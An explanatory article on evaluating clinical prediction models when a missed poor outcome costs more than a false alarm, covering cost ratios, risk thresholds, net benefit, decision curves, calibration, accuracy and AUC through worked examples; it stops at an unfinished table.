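# Choosing evaluation metrics for clinical prediction models when a missed poor outcome costs far more than a false alarm

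## Risk scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates the probability of an outcome from facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and test results. Diagnostic models estimate whether a condition is present now, such as whether a tumour is malignant, while prognostic models estimate whether something will happen later, such as death within 30 days. Doctors use both to decide whom to test further, watch more closely or treat. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline on reporting such models, mentions EuroSCORE II for cardiac surgery, the Gail model for breast cancer and FRAX for fractures among the well-known ones. Researchers publish thousands more every year, often several for the same condition.

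People usually choose between clinical prediction models by comparing them on a metric such as accuracy, AUC, F1, sensitivity at a fixed specificity, or net benefit. These metrics can rank the same two models in opposite orders. A model can fail to flag a patient who has the poor outcome (a miss) or flag a patient who doesn't (a false alarm), and each metric weighs these errors differently. In medicine the two are rarely equally harmful. An overlooked cancer, for example, usually does far more harm than an unnecessary scan, so a metric that gives both errors the same weight can favour the wrong model.

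### From a patient's data to a flag

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equation for one model, a logistic regression for the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. The model starts from a constant and adds or subtracts an amount for each predictor. Low blood pressure adds 1.39, for example, and a fast heart rate adds 0.65. If the sum is LP, the risk is exp(LP) / (1 + exp(LP)), which always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a 60-year-old man's electrocardiogram shows ST elevation (a sign of an acute heart attack) in four leads, and he has none of the model's other risk factors. His sum is −4.40 and his risk is 1.2%. If he also had low blood pressure and a fast heart rate, the sum would be −2.36 and the risk 8.6%. Machine learning models replace the sum with a more complicated calculation, but most still produce a number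 of this kind.

To turn a risk such as 8.6% into a decision, the model's users set a risk threshold, t, and the model flags every patient whose risk is at or above it. The right value of t depends on the cost ratio, which is the harm of one miss divided by the harm of one false alarm.

Some systems return a score that looks like a probability but isn't one. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside the electronic records of many US hospitals, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but a score of 25 does not mean a 25% risk. Each health system chooses the score that triggers the alert. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used 25, the value Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

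### The four cells

Once the outcomes are known, every patient falls into one of four cells. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of patients in each cell for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The counts cover 894 women at a threshold of 10%, which specialists often recommend for choosing between advanced and conservative surgery.

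| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (risk 10% or more) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives (false alarms) | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives (misses) | 296 true negatives | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Acting on these flags would mean conservative surgery for 20 women with cancer and advanced surgery for 164 women without it. The basic measures are all fractions of these counts, with TP, FP, FN and TN for the four cells:

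| Measure | Formula | ADNEX at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence: share of all patients who have the poor outcome | (TP + FN) / all | 434/894 = 49% |
| Sensitivity: share of patients with the poor outcome who get a flag | TP / (TP + FN) | 414/434 = 95% |
| Specificity: share of patients without the poor outcome who get no flag | TN / (TN + FP) | 296/460 = 64% |
| Positive predictive value: share of flagged patients who have the poor outcome | TP / (TP + FP) | 414/578 = 72% |
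| Negative predictive value: share of unflagged patients who do not have it | TN / (TN + FN) | 296/316 = 94% |

Sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the outcome, which nobody knows when the model makes its prediction. Van Calster and colleagues regard the predictive values as more clinically relevant because they are conditional on the flag, which the doctor can see.

The counts in the table also depend on what is treated as one case. The sepsis model scores each patient many times a day, and Tuttle and colleagues counted its results in two ways, using the same alert score. When they counted each hospital stay once, by its highest score, the positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. When they checked the score hour by hour against the next eight hours, it was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. In the example that follows, each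 patient counts once.

### Ten thousand patients, two models

Suppose 10,000 patients come into a hospital and 500 of them will have the poor outcome, a prevalence of 5%. Model A sorts the patients into three risk groups and model B sorts them into two. Real models usually make much finer distinctions, but a few large groups keep the arithmetic simple enough to do by hand.

| Model and group | Patients | With the poor outcome | Without it | Share with the outcome |
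|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 1,250 | 300 | 950 | 24% |
| A, middle | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| A, low | 6,750 | 100 | 6,650 | 1.5% |
| B, high | 3,300 | 450 | 2,850 | 13.6% |
| B, low | 6,700 | 50 | 6,650 | 0.7% |

The last column is also the risk each model should predict for patients in that group. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. For example, about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% should have the outcome. Checking calibration requires groups of patients or a smoothed curve through many patients, because a single patient either has the outcome or does not. Both models here are perfectly calibrated.

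Calibration matters as soon as there is a threshold. With t at 8%, model A flags its high group, 1,250 patients. If all its predictions were doubled, to 48%, 10% and 3%, the patients would stay in the same order, so the model would separate the sick from the well exactly as before. But the middle group would lie above 8%, and the number of flags would rise to 3,250. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a real case. QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham both predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and they ranked people about equally well in a validation on 2 million British patients. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011, which was well calibrated, would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74. NICE Framingham, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

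### The same flag in a rarer disease

If only model A's high group is flagged, the model catches 300 of the 500 patients with the poor outcome, so its sensitivity is 60%. It also raises 950 false alarms among the other 9,500 patients, so its specificity is 90%. Of its 1,250 flags, 300 are correct, a positive predictive value of 24%.

Now keep the sensitivity and specificity as they are and change only how common the outcome is. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, give the general formula:

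positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For 10,000 patients it works out as follows.

| Prevalence | Patients with the outcome | Caught (60%) | False alarms (10% of the rest) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 60% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 900 | 40% |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 950 | 24% |
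| 2% | 200 | 120 | 980 | 11% |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 990 | 6% |

Between the top row and the bottom, the number of patients without the outcome, who produce the false alarms, rises only from 8,000 to 9,900, while the group that produces the true positives shrinks twentyfold. Positive predictive value therefore falls. Negative predictive value rises from 90% to 99.6%, largely because there are fewer poor outcomes to miss.

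The same arithmetic applies to very good tests. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) describes an 18-year-old student whose HIV screening test was repeatedly reactive after she gave blood, while a second type of test was indeterminate. The screening test had a sensitivity of almost 100% and a specificity of 99.5%. But only about 2 in 10,000 women like her had the virus at the time, so screening 10,000 of them would produce about 2 true positives and 50 false ones. Her chance of being infected was therefore around 4%.

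The table holds only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the population changes, and often they don't. Tuttle and colleagues split their hospital stays by age. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), yet the positive predictive value was lower in the older group (13.7% against 22.9%). With fixed sensitivity and specificity, the formula would have given a much higher value for the older group. Older patients crossed the alert score far more often whether or not they developed sepsis, so sensitivity was higher than in the younger group (67% against 35%) and specificity was lower (68% against 99%). The formula was still correct for each age group, but only with that group's own sensitivity and specificity.

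### Moving the threshold

ADNEX's 95% sensitivity in the table above depends on the 10% threshold. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) tested the same model on another set of patients at several thresholds. At 6%, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 61%. At 50%, sensitivity fell to 76% and specificity rose to 90%. They conclude that "there is no such thing as 'the' sensitivity of a risk model". A sensitivity means little without the specificity at the same threshold, and the two together are called the model's operating point.

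The same threshold can also give different sensitivity and specificity at different sites, especially when the model's output is a score. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the Epic model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. To reach a sensitivity of 60%, one system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. Specificity at those settings ranged from 83% to 96%.

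The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots a model's sensitivity on the vertical axis against its false alarm rate (one minus specificity) on the horizontal axis, for every possible threshold. As Provost and Fawcett explain in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, the lower left corner represents never raising an alarm, the upper right corner always raising one, and the upper left corner perfect classification. One point is better than another if it lies above it, to its left, or both.

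Models A and B both have an area under this curve (AUC) of 0.80. This means that, for a randomly chosen pair of patients, one with the outcome and one without, each model gives the higher risk to the patient with the outcome 80% of the time, counting ties as half. But their curves have different shapes. Here are two operating points for each model.

| Specificity | Model | Flagged patients | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
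|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | A | high group (1,250) | 300 | 200 | 950 | 60% | 24.0% |
| 90% | B | random third of high group (1,100) | 150 | 350 | 950 | 30% | 13.6% |
| 70% | A | high and middle groups (3,250) | 400 | 100 | 2,850 | 80% | 12.3% |
| 70% | B | high group (3,300) | 450 | 50 | 2,850 | 90% | 13.6% |

The random third is needed because model B gives all 3,300 patients in its high group the same risk, so any threshold flags all of them or none. Flagging all of them produces 2,850 false alarms, three times as many as a specificity of 90% allows. The only way to meet that limit with model B is to flag a randomly chosen third of the group, which on average catches a third of its 450 events. On the ROC curve, patients with tied risks form a straight segment, and flagging a random third corresponds to the point one third of the way along it.

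At 90% specificity, model A catches twice as many patients as model B for the same number of false alarms. At 70%, B catches 50 more than A. The two curves cross at a specificity of 75%, where each model would catch 375 patients.

A hospital that allows at most 950 false alarms would choose model A, which at that limit misses 200 of the 500 patients with the poor outcome. Flagging model B's whole high group would miss only 50 but raise 1,900 more false alarms. Which option is better depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

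## From the cost of a miss to a threshold and a net benefit

Adding up misses and false alarms requires a common unit, and the harm of one false alarm is convenient. A miss then counts as r units, where r is the cost ratio, and the total harm of an option is r × misses + false alarms. If a miss is 5 times as harmful as a false alarm, the total for model A at 90% specificity is 5 × 200 + 950 = 1,950 units. The total for flagging model B's high group is 5 × 50 + 2,850 = 3,100, so A is better. If a miss is 50 times as harmful, A's total is 10,950 units and B's is 5,350, so B is better.

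### The threshold for one patient

The same unit gives the risk threshold. Suppose a patient has a risk p of the poor outcome. Without a flag, the chance of a miss is p, so the expected cost is p × r. With a flag, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

1 − p < p × r

1 < p × (1 + r)

p > 1 / (1 + r)

The threshold is therefore t = 1/(1 + r). Rearranging gives r = (1 − t)/t, so choosing a threshold implicitly sets a cost ratio.

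| Cost ratio r | Threshold t |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 50 | 2.0% |
| 99 | 1% |

Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, note that people often use a threshold of 50% by default. This default is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. The formula does not include prevalence, because a calibrated risk already reflects it.

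This derivation gave correct decisions a cost of zero, although a correct flag can still mean an operation or a biopsy. The formula holds anyway if both harms are differences. The harm of a miss is how much worse off a patient with the poor outcome is without a flag than with one. The harm of a false alarm is how much worse off a patient without the outcome is with a flag than without. Millard and colleagues write U for the value of each of the four cells and look for the risk at which flagging and not flagging are equally good:

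t × U(TP) + (1 − t) × U(FP) = t × U(FN) + (1 − t) × U(TN)

Rearranging gives [U(TP) − U(FN)] / [U(TN) − U(FP)] = (1 − t)/t, and the left-hand side is r.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a cardiac event by 10% and causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. The event and the side effect are equally harmful. Among 100 people who would otherwise have the event, the drug prevents 10 events and causes 1 side effect, a net gain of 9. Among 100 people who would not have had it, the drug causes 1 side effect, a net loss of 1. The cost ratio r is therefore 9, and the threshold is 10%. If the drug prevented 20% of events, r would be 19 and the threshold 5%. So r depends on the treatment as well as the outcome. If no treatment can change a poor outcome,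 r is low however bad the outcome is, because a flag would not have helped.

Pauker and Kassirer brought this reasoning into clinical medicine in a 1975 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They defined the cost of treatment as what a healthy patient loses by getting it, and its benefit as what a sick patient gains. The threshold is cost/(cost + benefit), which equals 1/(1 + r). In their simple model, as Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi describe it in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, the patient either has one particular illness or does not, an effective treatment exists, and the doctor must decide whether to give it without being sure of the diagnosis. Gouvernet and colleagues add that doctors were reluctant to let costs influence treatment, and that people are poor at judging probabilities and at quantifying how good or bad an outcome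 is.

### The same rule on the ROC curve

The threshold rule needs a calibrated risk for each patient. A second form of it works on the ROC curve and needs only sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. The cost per patient at any operating point is

prevalence × r × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Lowering the threshold moves the operating point up and to the right. Each step to the right adds false alarms in proportion to 1 − prevalence, and each step up removes misses, worth prevalence × r. The two balance where the slope of the curve is

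(1 − prevalence) / (prevalence × r)

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only while the curve is steeper than this. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) used decision theory to choose the cutoff of a diagnostic test in the same year that Pauker and Kassirer's article appeared.

In the running example the prevalence is 5%, so the critical slope is 0.95/(0.05 × r) = 19/r, which is 0.38 at r = 50. Model A's curve has three straight segments, one for each risk group, with slopes of 6, 1 and 0.29. A's best operating point therefore flags the high and middle groups but not the low one. Model B's segments have slopes of 3 and 0.14, so only its high group should be flagged. The threshold formula gives the same answer, because only A's low group (1.5%) and B's low group (0.7%) fall below 2.0%.

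The slope rule also shows that a high specificity can be right even when a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, if the outcome is rare enough. If 1% of patients had the outcome and the two ROC curves stayed the same, the critical slope at r = 50 would be 99/50, or about 2. Model A's middle segment is flatter than that, so A should flag only its high group, at a specificity of 90%. This would also be better than flagging B's high group.

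### Net benefit

Total cost depends on the unit and on the number of patients. Net benefit is a rescaled version that counts in true positives per patient:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

N is the number of patients. Because t/(1 − t) equals 1/r, the formula subtracts one true positive for every r false alarms. For model B's high group at r = 50, the net benefit is 450/10,000 − (2,850/10,000)/50 = 0.045 − 0.0057 = 0.039.

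A net benefit means little by itself, so people compare it with the net benefit of two strategies that need no model. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of zero. Flagging everyone catches every poor outcome but raises a false alarm for every other patient. The table compares all five options at r = 50.

| Strategy | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms | Net benefit |
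|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 500 | 0 | 25,000 | 0 |
| Model A, 90% specificity | 300 | 200 | 950 | 10,950 | 0.028 |
| Model A, 70% specificity | 400 | 100 | 2,850 | 7,850 | 0.034 |
| Model B, 70% specificity | 450 | 50 | 2,850 | 5,350 | 0.039 |
| Flag everyone | 500 | 0 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 0.031 |

If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, a hospital that insisted on 90% specificity would do better to flag all 10,000 patients as high-risk than to use model A. The same is true for any r above about 43, because flagging everyone catches 200 more poor outcomes than model A does and raises 8,550 more false alarms, or about 43 for each extra poor outcome caught.

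Dividing the extra false alarms by the extra patients caught gives the value of r above which each option becomes better than the one before it. Model A at 90% specificity catches 300 patients for 950 false alarms, or about 3.2 false alarms per patient. Switching to model B at 70% specificity catches another 150 patients for 1,900 more false alarms, or 12.7 per patient. Flagging everyone catches the last 50 for another 6,650, or 133 per patient. The best choice is therefore to flag nobody if r is below 3.2, use A at 90% specificity if r is between 3.2 and 12.7, use B at 70% if r is between 12.7 and 133, and flag everyone if r is higher. Model A at 70% specificity is never the best choice, because B at 70% catches 50 more patients for the same number of false alarms.

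### How to read a decision curve

Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 so that comparisons of models would not depend on a single cost ratio. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold t. Each t determines both which patients are flagged and how much a false alarm counts. Here are some points on the curves for the running example.

| Threshold t | Cost ratio r | Model A | Model B | Flag everyone | Flag nobody |
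|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 2% | 49 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.019 | 0.013 | −0.056 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.188 | 0 |

A reader of the decision curves finds the threshold that suits the decision and checks which strategy has the highest net benefit there. Model B is highest at 2% and model A at 10%. Their curves cross at 7.3%, the threshold for r = 12.7. The net benefit of flagging everyone falls to zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. At 1%, model A's curve coincides with the line for flagging everyone, because even A's low-risk group is above the threshold and so the model flags every patient.

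*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) works through a hypothetical study of 100 men with raised levels of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker for prostate cancer. Of these men, 25 have an aggressive tumour. A new marker is positive in 72 men, 22 of whom have such a tumour, so biopsying only those 72 would avoid 25 unnecessary biopsies and miss 3 cancers. A urologist who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one aggressive cancer has a threshold of 10% and an r of 9. At that threshold, the net benefit is 0.25 − 0.75/9 = 0.167 for biopsying every man and 0.22 − 0.50/9 = 0.164 for using the marker, so the marker is slightly worse. At a threshold of 20% the values are 0.063 and 0.095, and the marker is clearly better. The two strategies have equal net benefit at a threshold of about 11%, where avoiding 25 unnecessary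 biopsies offsets missing 3 cancers. The marker's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33% are the same at every threshold, so a urologist cannot decide from them alone whether to use it.

Vickers and colleagues draw their decision curves only up to a threshold of 20%, because no reasonable doctor or patient would require a higher risk than that before agreeing to a biopsy. Anyone drawing a decision curve has to choose such a range first, usually by asking doctors, because a model can look excellent at thresholds nobody would use.

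At r = 50, model B's net benefit is 0.0083 higher than that of flagging everyone. This is equivalent to 83 more true positives per 10,000 patients with no extra false alarms or, multiplying by r, 4,150 fewer false alarms with no extra misses. Counting false alarms is more natural where doctors already treat everyone and hope to treat fewer. In *Decision curve analysis revisited*, Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) call the first measure the net benefit for the treated and the second the net benefit for the untreated. Both measures lead to the same choice of model.

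In theory any improvement in net benefit is worth having, but collecting the data for a model can be a burden. To account for this, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking for the most patients a doctor would test to find one case if the test were perfect. The test harm is one divided by that number, and it is subtracted from the model's net benefit. Model B's lead of 0.0083 over flagging everyone would disappear if the model needed a procedure that doctors would use on no more than about 120 patients to find one case.

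### Expected cost and cost curves

Computer scientists more often use expected cost, which is r × FN/N + FP/N, or the total cost in the table above divided by the number of patients. It contains the same information as net benefit:

net benefit = prevalence − (expected cost)/r

For model B at r = 50, net benefit is 0.05 − 0.535/50 = 0.039, as before. The two measures always rank models in the same order when the operating points and r are the same. They differ in how the analyst finds the operating point. For net benefit, the analyst applies the threshold 1/(1 + r) to the model's unadjusted predicted risks. For expected cost, the analyst tries every threshold on the data and keeps the one that minimizes it.

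If model B's risks were all ten times too low, 1.4% for the high group and 0.07% for the low one, its AUC would still be 0.80. But at a threshold of 2% it would flag nobody, and its net benefit would fall from 0.039 to zero. The lowest expected cost across thresholds would not change, because a threshold of 1% would still separate the two groups. Similarly, when Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the threshold with the lowest expected cost at r = 9 moved from 6% to 15%, but the expected cost stayed the same. Net benefit is therefore the better measure for a hospital that will use a model as supplied, since the lowest expected cost shows what the model could achieve only after the hospital tunes the threshold on its own patients.

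Drummond and Holte developed the cost curve, a graph of expected cost, for classifiers of all kinds. In the version that Millard and colleagues compare with decision curves, the horizontal axis shows the cost of a false alarm as a share of the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss, which is 1/(1 + r), or t. The vertical axis shows the loss, so lower is better. Each point on the ROC curve becomes a straight line, and the cost curve is the lower edge of all these lines. Millard and colleagues consider it optimistic because nobody is sure to find the best threshold in practice. The Brier curve instead sets the threshold equal to t, as a decision curve does. The area under it is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risks and the outcomes.

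Millard and colleagues prove that net benefit equals the prevalence minus the Brier curve's loss divided by 2(1 − t). At any one threshold t, the same model therefore does best on both a decision curve and a Brier curve. Averages over several thresholds can favour different models, because a decision curve fixes the cost of a miss at 1 and varies the cost of a false alarm with t, whereas a Brier curve fixes the sum of the two costs at 2. The same difference in net benefit therefore converts to almost twice as much Brier loss at a threshold of 2% as at 50%. Neither assumption about costs holds in general. In one of their examples, a doctor can offer lifestyle advice alone at a lower risk of cardiovascular disease and add statins at a higher one, so the cost of a miss and the sum of the two costs both differ between the two thresholds.

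### When the prevalence is uncertain

A decision curve covers a range of cost ratios but only one prevalence, that of the patients in the study. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the cost ratio and averages net benefit over a range of prevalences. Experts or earlier data can set the lower and upper limits of that range.

The calculation adjusts every predicted risk to each prevalence in the range. It multiplies the odds of the outcome by the new prevalence odds and divides them by the old ones. If the prevalence in the running example rose from 5% to 10%, the risk in model A's high group would rise from 24% to 40%. The adjusted risks then determine who is flagged, and therefore the net benefit at that prevalence. The average gives equal weight to equal steps in the log odds of the prevalence, so for a range from 1 in 10,000 to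 1 in 100, about half the weight lies below 1 in 1,000.

As the assumed prevalence rises, each patient's adjusted risk crosses the threshold at one particular point, and Flores and colleagues prove that the whole average reduces to a simple formula, so nobody has to repeat this calculation for hundreds of prevalences. The formula is a version of the log score, a standard measure based on the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. The ordinary log score averages over every possible prevalence, including many that no hospital will ever see. The new version replaces any risk outside the relevant range with the nearest end of that range, so errors beyond it no longer count.

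They illustrate the idea on public data from intensive care units, using the APACHE IV score to predict death in hospital and giving the two errors equal costs. The AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. Averaging over prevalences let them split performance into discrimination and calibration, both measured on the same scale. The score separated patients who died from those who survived more sharply among African American patients, but it was badly miscalibrated for them and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients. They point out that the public data include too few African American patients to draw firm conclusions.

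The average is most useful when different models are better in different parts of the range. It would add little in the running example, because at r = 50 model B has a higher net benefit than model A at every prevalence from 2% to 10%. A more serious limitation is that the adjustment assumes patients with the outcome have the same distribution of scores everywhere, and so do patients without it. Tuttle and colleagues' sepsis data do not fit this assumption, because older patients without sepsis had much higher scores than younger patients without it.

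### Two tests for a metric

Van Calster and colleagues wrote their guidance for STRATOS, an international initiative on methods for analysing observational studies. They assessed 32 performance measures against two criteria.

One test of a measure is whether it is proper, meaning that, on average, no model can get a better value than one that gives every patient's correct risk. The demonstration uses simulated patients, whose correct risks are known. Of these patients, 30% have the outcome, and the threshold is 10%. Each distorted version of the risks divides every risk below a chosen cut-off by ten and moves every risk above it nine tenths of the way to 100%. The table shows the results for the correct risks and for two of the distorted versions.

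| Measure | Correct risks | Distorted around 30% | Distorted around 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| Accuracy | 0.408 | 0.678 | 0.737 |
| F1 | 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.437 |
| Net benefit | 0.231 | 0.183 | 0.096 |

The version with the highest accuracy has the lowest net benefit. At a threshold of 10%, a patient whose correct risk is 25% should be flagged, but both distorted versions give a risk of 2.5%, so the patient is not flagged. Most such patients do not have the outcome, so removing their flags raises accuracy. But accuracy weights misses and false alarms equally, while a 10% threshold implies that a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. Accuracy is proper only at a threshold of 50%. Sensitivity alone is also improper, because overstating everyone's risk can raise it.

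Net benefit and AUC pass a weaker form of this test. No model can score better than the correct risks, but some incorrect risks can score equally well. AUC stays the same under any distortion that keeps patients in the same order, and net benefit stays the same if each patient remains on the correct side of the threshold. The Brier score and the log score are strictly proper, so only the correct risks achieve the best value.

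The other test is whether a measure has a clear focus. It should describe either purely statistical performance or the quality of decisions, and if it describes decisions, it must properly include the costs of errors. AUC passes as a purely statistical measure, and net benefit and expected cost pass as measures of decisions. The partial AUC, which covers only the part of the ROC curve above some minimum sensitivity or specificity, fails. Setting that minimum involves an unstated judgement about costs, and the threshold implied by the minimum changes with the prevalence and the rest of the curve. This test is more a matter of opinion than properness, which is a mathematical property. Still, the same criticism applies to requiring a specificity of 90%, which is the wrong constraint in the running example at r = 50 and the right one at r = 10.

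Seventeen measures pass both tests, fourteen pass one, and F1 passes neither. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every study report four things:

- the AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome

The final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025 with the same counts and the same four recommendations as the preprint.

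A measure can pass both tests and still not show which of two models to use. Models A and B have the same AUC and are both perfectly calibrated. The plot of predicted risks would show that they differ, but only net benefit shows which one to use. Vickers, who helped invent decision curves, co-wrote the guidance, but cost curves offer some reassurance because they come from a different research tradition and lead to the same choice of model at any given threshold.

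### Objections to net benefit

A common complaint is that the cost ratio is subjective and varies from patient to patient. Someone with young children may fear a missed cancer far more than a biopsy, while an older patient may fear the biopsy more. Decision curves avoid much of this problem, because people do not have to agree on a ratio if one model is best across the whole range of reasonable ones. If everybody's r lies between 20 and 100, model B is best for all of them. If the range is 5 to 50, the curves cross inside it, and the hospital has to narrow the range or use different models for different patients. Sometimes the ratio also differs systematically between groups. Millard and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer screening, where younger men may need a lower threshold because they have more years of life to gain from an early diagnosis. A single threshold would then be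 wrong for many men, so the analysis has to treat the age groups separately.

Net benefit also depends on calibration, as model B showed when its predicted risks were ten times too low. A model with excellent discrimination may look useless only because it is poorly calibrated, which is easy to fix, but patients bear the consequences until someone fixes it. Vickers and colleagues cite a British validation in which the Framingham model for cardiovascular disease had a net benefit of zero or less at a widely used threshold, so doctors who followed it would have done no better than by treating nobody. To separate poor calibration from poor discrimination, Millard and colleagues suggest adding an upper envelope to the graph, a line showing the highest net benefit the model could reach at each threshold if it were perfectly recalibrated. In their simulated example, the gap between this line and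 the model's own curve was large for thresholds between 10% and 60%. A large gap is a reason to recalibrate the model before rejecting it.

Many decisions involve more than one threshold. A doctor who suspects an illness can do nothing, order a test or start treatment. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived one threshold between doing nothing and testing, and another between testing and treating. A decision curve can show a model's net benefit at both. But if one model is better at the lower threshold and another at the higher, somebody has to decide how much each threshold matters, because the curve doesn't provide those weights. Simply averaging the net benefits means accepting the decision curve's assumption that a miss is equally harmful at both thresholds.

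The most difficult objection is that net benefit is linear, so it subtracts as much for the 2,850th false alarm as for the first. Hospital staff who receive too many false alarms may stop responding, and then the correct alarms lose their value too. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes doctors and patients act on the threshold they have chosen, and they recommend studies that measure a model's effect on decisions and outcomes.

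In the running example, at r = 50, model B at 70% specificity has a net benefit of 0.0393 and model A at 90% has 0.0281. Suppose that staff act on all of A's 1,250 flags but only some of B's 3,300, and that they ignore flags at random. B's net benefit then shrinks in proportion to the share of flags they act on, and A becomes the better choice if that share falls below 72%. Limiting false alarms can therefore make sense even when misses are much more harmful, because of how staff respond to alarms, which a hospital can measure.

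A metric can also include a rising cost. The 2022 PhysioNet Challenge, a public competition to write algorithms that detect heart problems from sound recordings, scored part of the task by estimated cost to a health system. The score added up the cost of running the algorithm on every patient, having an expert examine each patient it flagged, treating those who needed it, and treating missed patients late or not at all. The cost of the experts rose steeply once the algorithm referred a large share of patients, because experts have limited time. With a score like this, the harm of one more false alarm depends on how many there already are, so r is not fixed and the formula 1/(1 + r) no longer gives the threshold. Developers have to calculate the total cost at each possible threshold and choose the one with the lowest total.

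## What accuracy and AUC measure, and what they leave out

Accuracy is the share of patients whom a model classifies correctly, (TP + TN)/N. In the running example, it ranks the five strategies in almost the opposite order to net benefit at r = 50. Accuracy looks neutral because calculating it doesn't require a judgment about how harmful each type of error is.

| Strategy | Caught | Correctly left unflagged | Accuracy | Net benefit at r = 50 |
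|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 9,500 | 95% | 0 |
| Model A, 90% specificity | 300 | 8,550 | 88.5% | 0.028 |
| Model B, 70% specificity | 450 | 6,650 | 71% | 0.039 |
| Model A, 70% specificity | 400 | 6,650 | 70.5% | 0.034 |
| Flag everyone | 500 | 0 | 5% | 0.031 |

Accuracy equals 1 − (misses + false alarms)/N, which is one minus the expected cost at r = 1. Compared with flagging nobody, flagging model A's high group gains 300 correct classifications and loses 950, so accuracy falls by 6.5 percentage points. A flag raises accuracy on average only if the patient's risk is above 50%, and the highest risk in either model is 24%. Flagging nobody would therefore be right if a miss were no worse than a false alarm, but few hospitals would take that view when the missed outcome is a death or a cancer.

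A model that never flags anyone appears better as the outcome becomes rarer. Its accuracy is 95% when 5% of patients have the outcome and 99% when 1% do. Accuracy is also hard to compare between groups of patients whose outcome rates differ. In the intensive care data that Flores and colleagues analysed, the difference in accuracy between African American and Caucasian patients came entirely from the groups' different death rates. At equal death rates, the model performed worse for African American patients.

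A common remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It is 50% for flagging nobody, 75% for model A at either specificity and 80% for model B at 70% specificity. Balanced accuracy gives the 500 patients with the outcome the same total weight as the 9,500 without it, so one miss counts as much as 19 false alarms. In general, a miss counts (1 − prevalence)/prevalence times as much as a false alarm. That ratio is plausible here, but it would rise to 99 if the prevalence fell to 1%, even if the harm of each error stayed the same. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, objects that people weight the two errors equally, or in inverse proportion to the size of each group, for convenience and without considering how serious the errors are.

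### AUC as a share of pairs and as an average

AUC doesn't require a threshold because it depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. In the running example, there are 500 × 9,500 = 4,750,000 pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without. AUC is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient with the outcome, counting each tie as half.

| Model and group | Patients with the outcome | Patients without it who rank lower | Patients without it who tie | Pairs won |
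|---|---|---|---|---|
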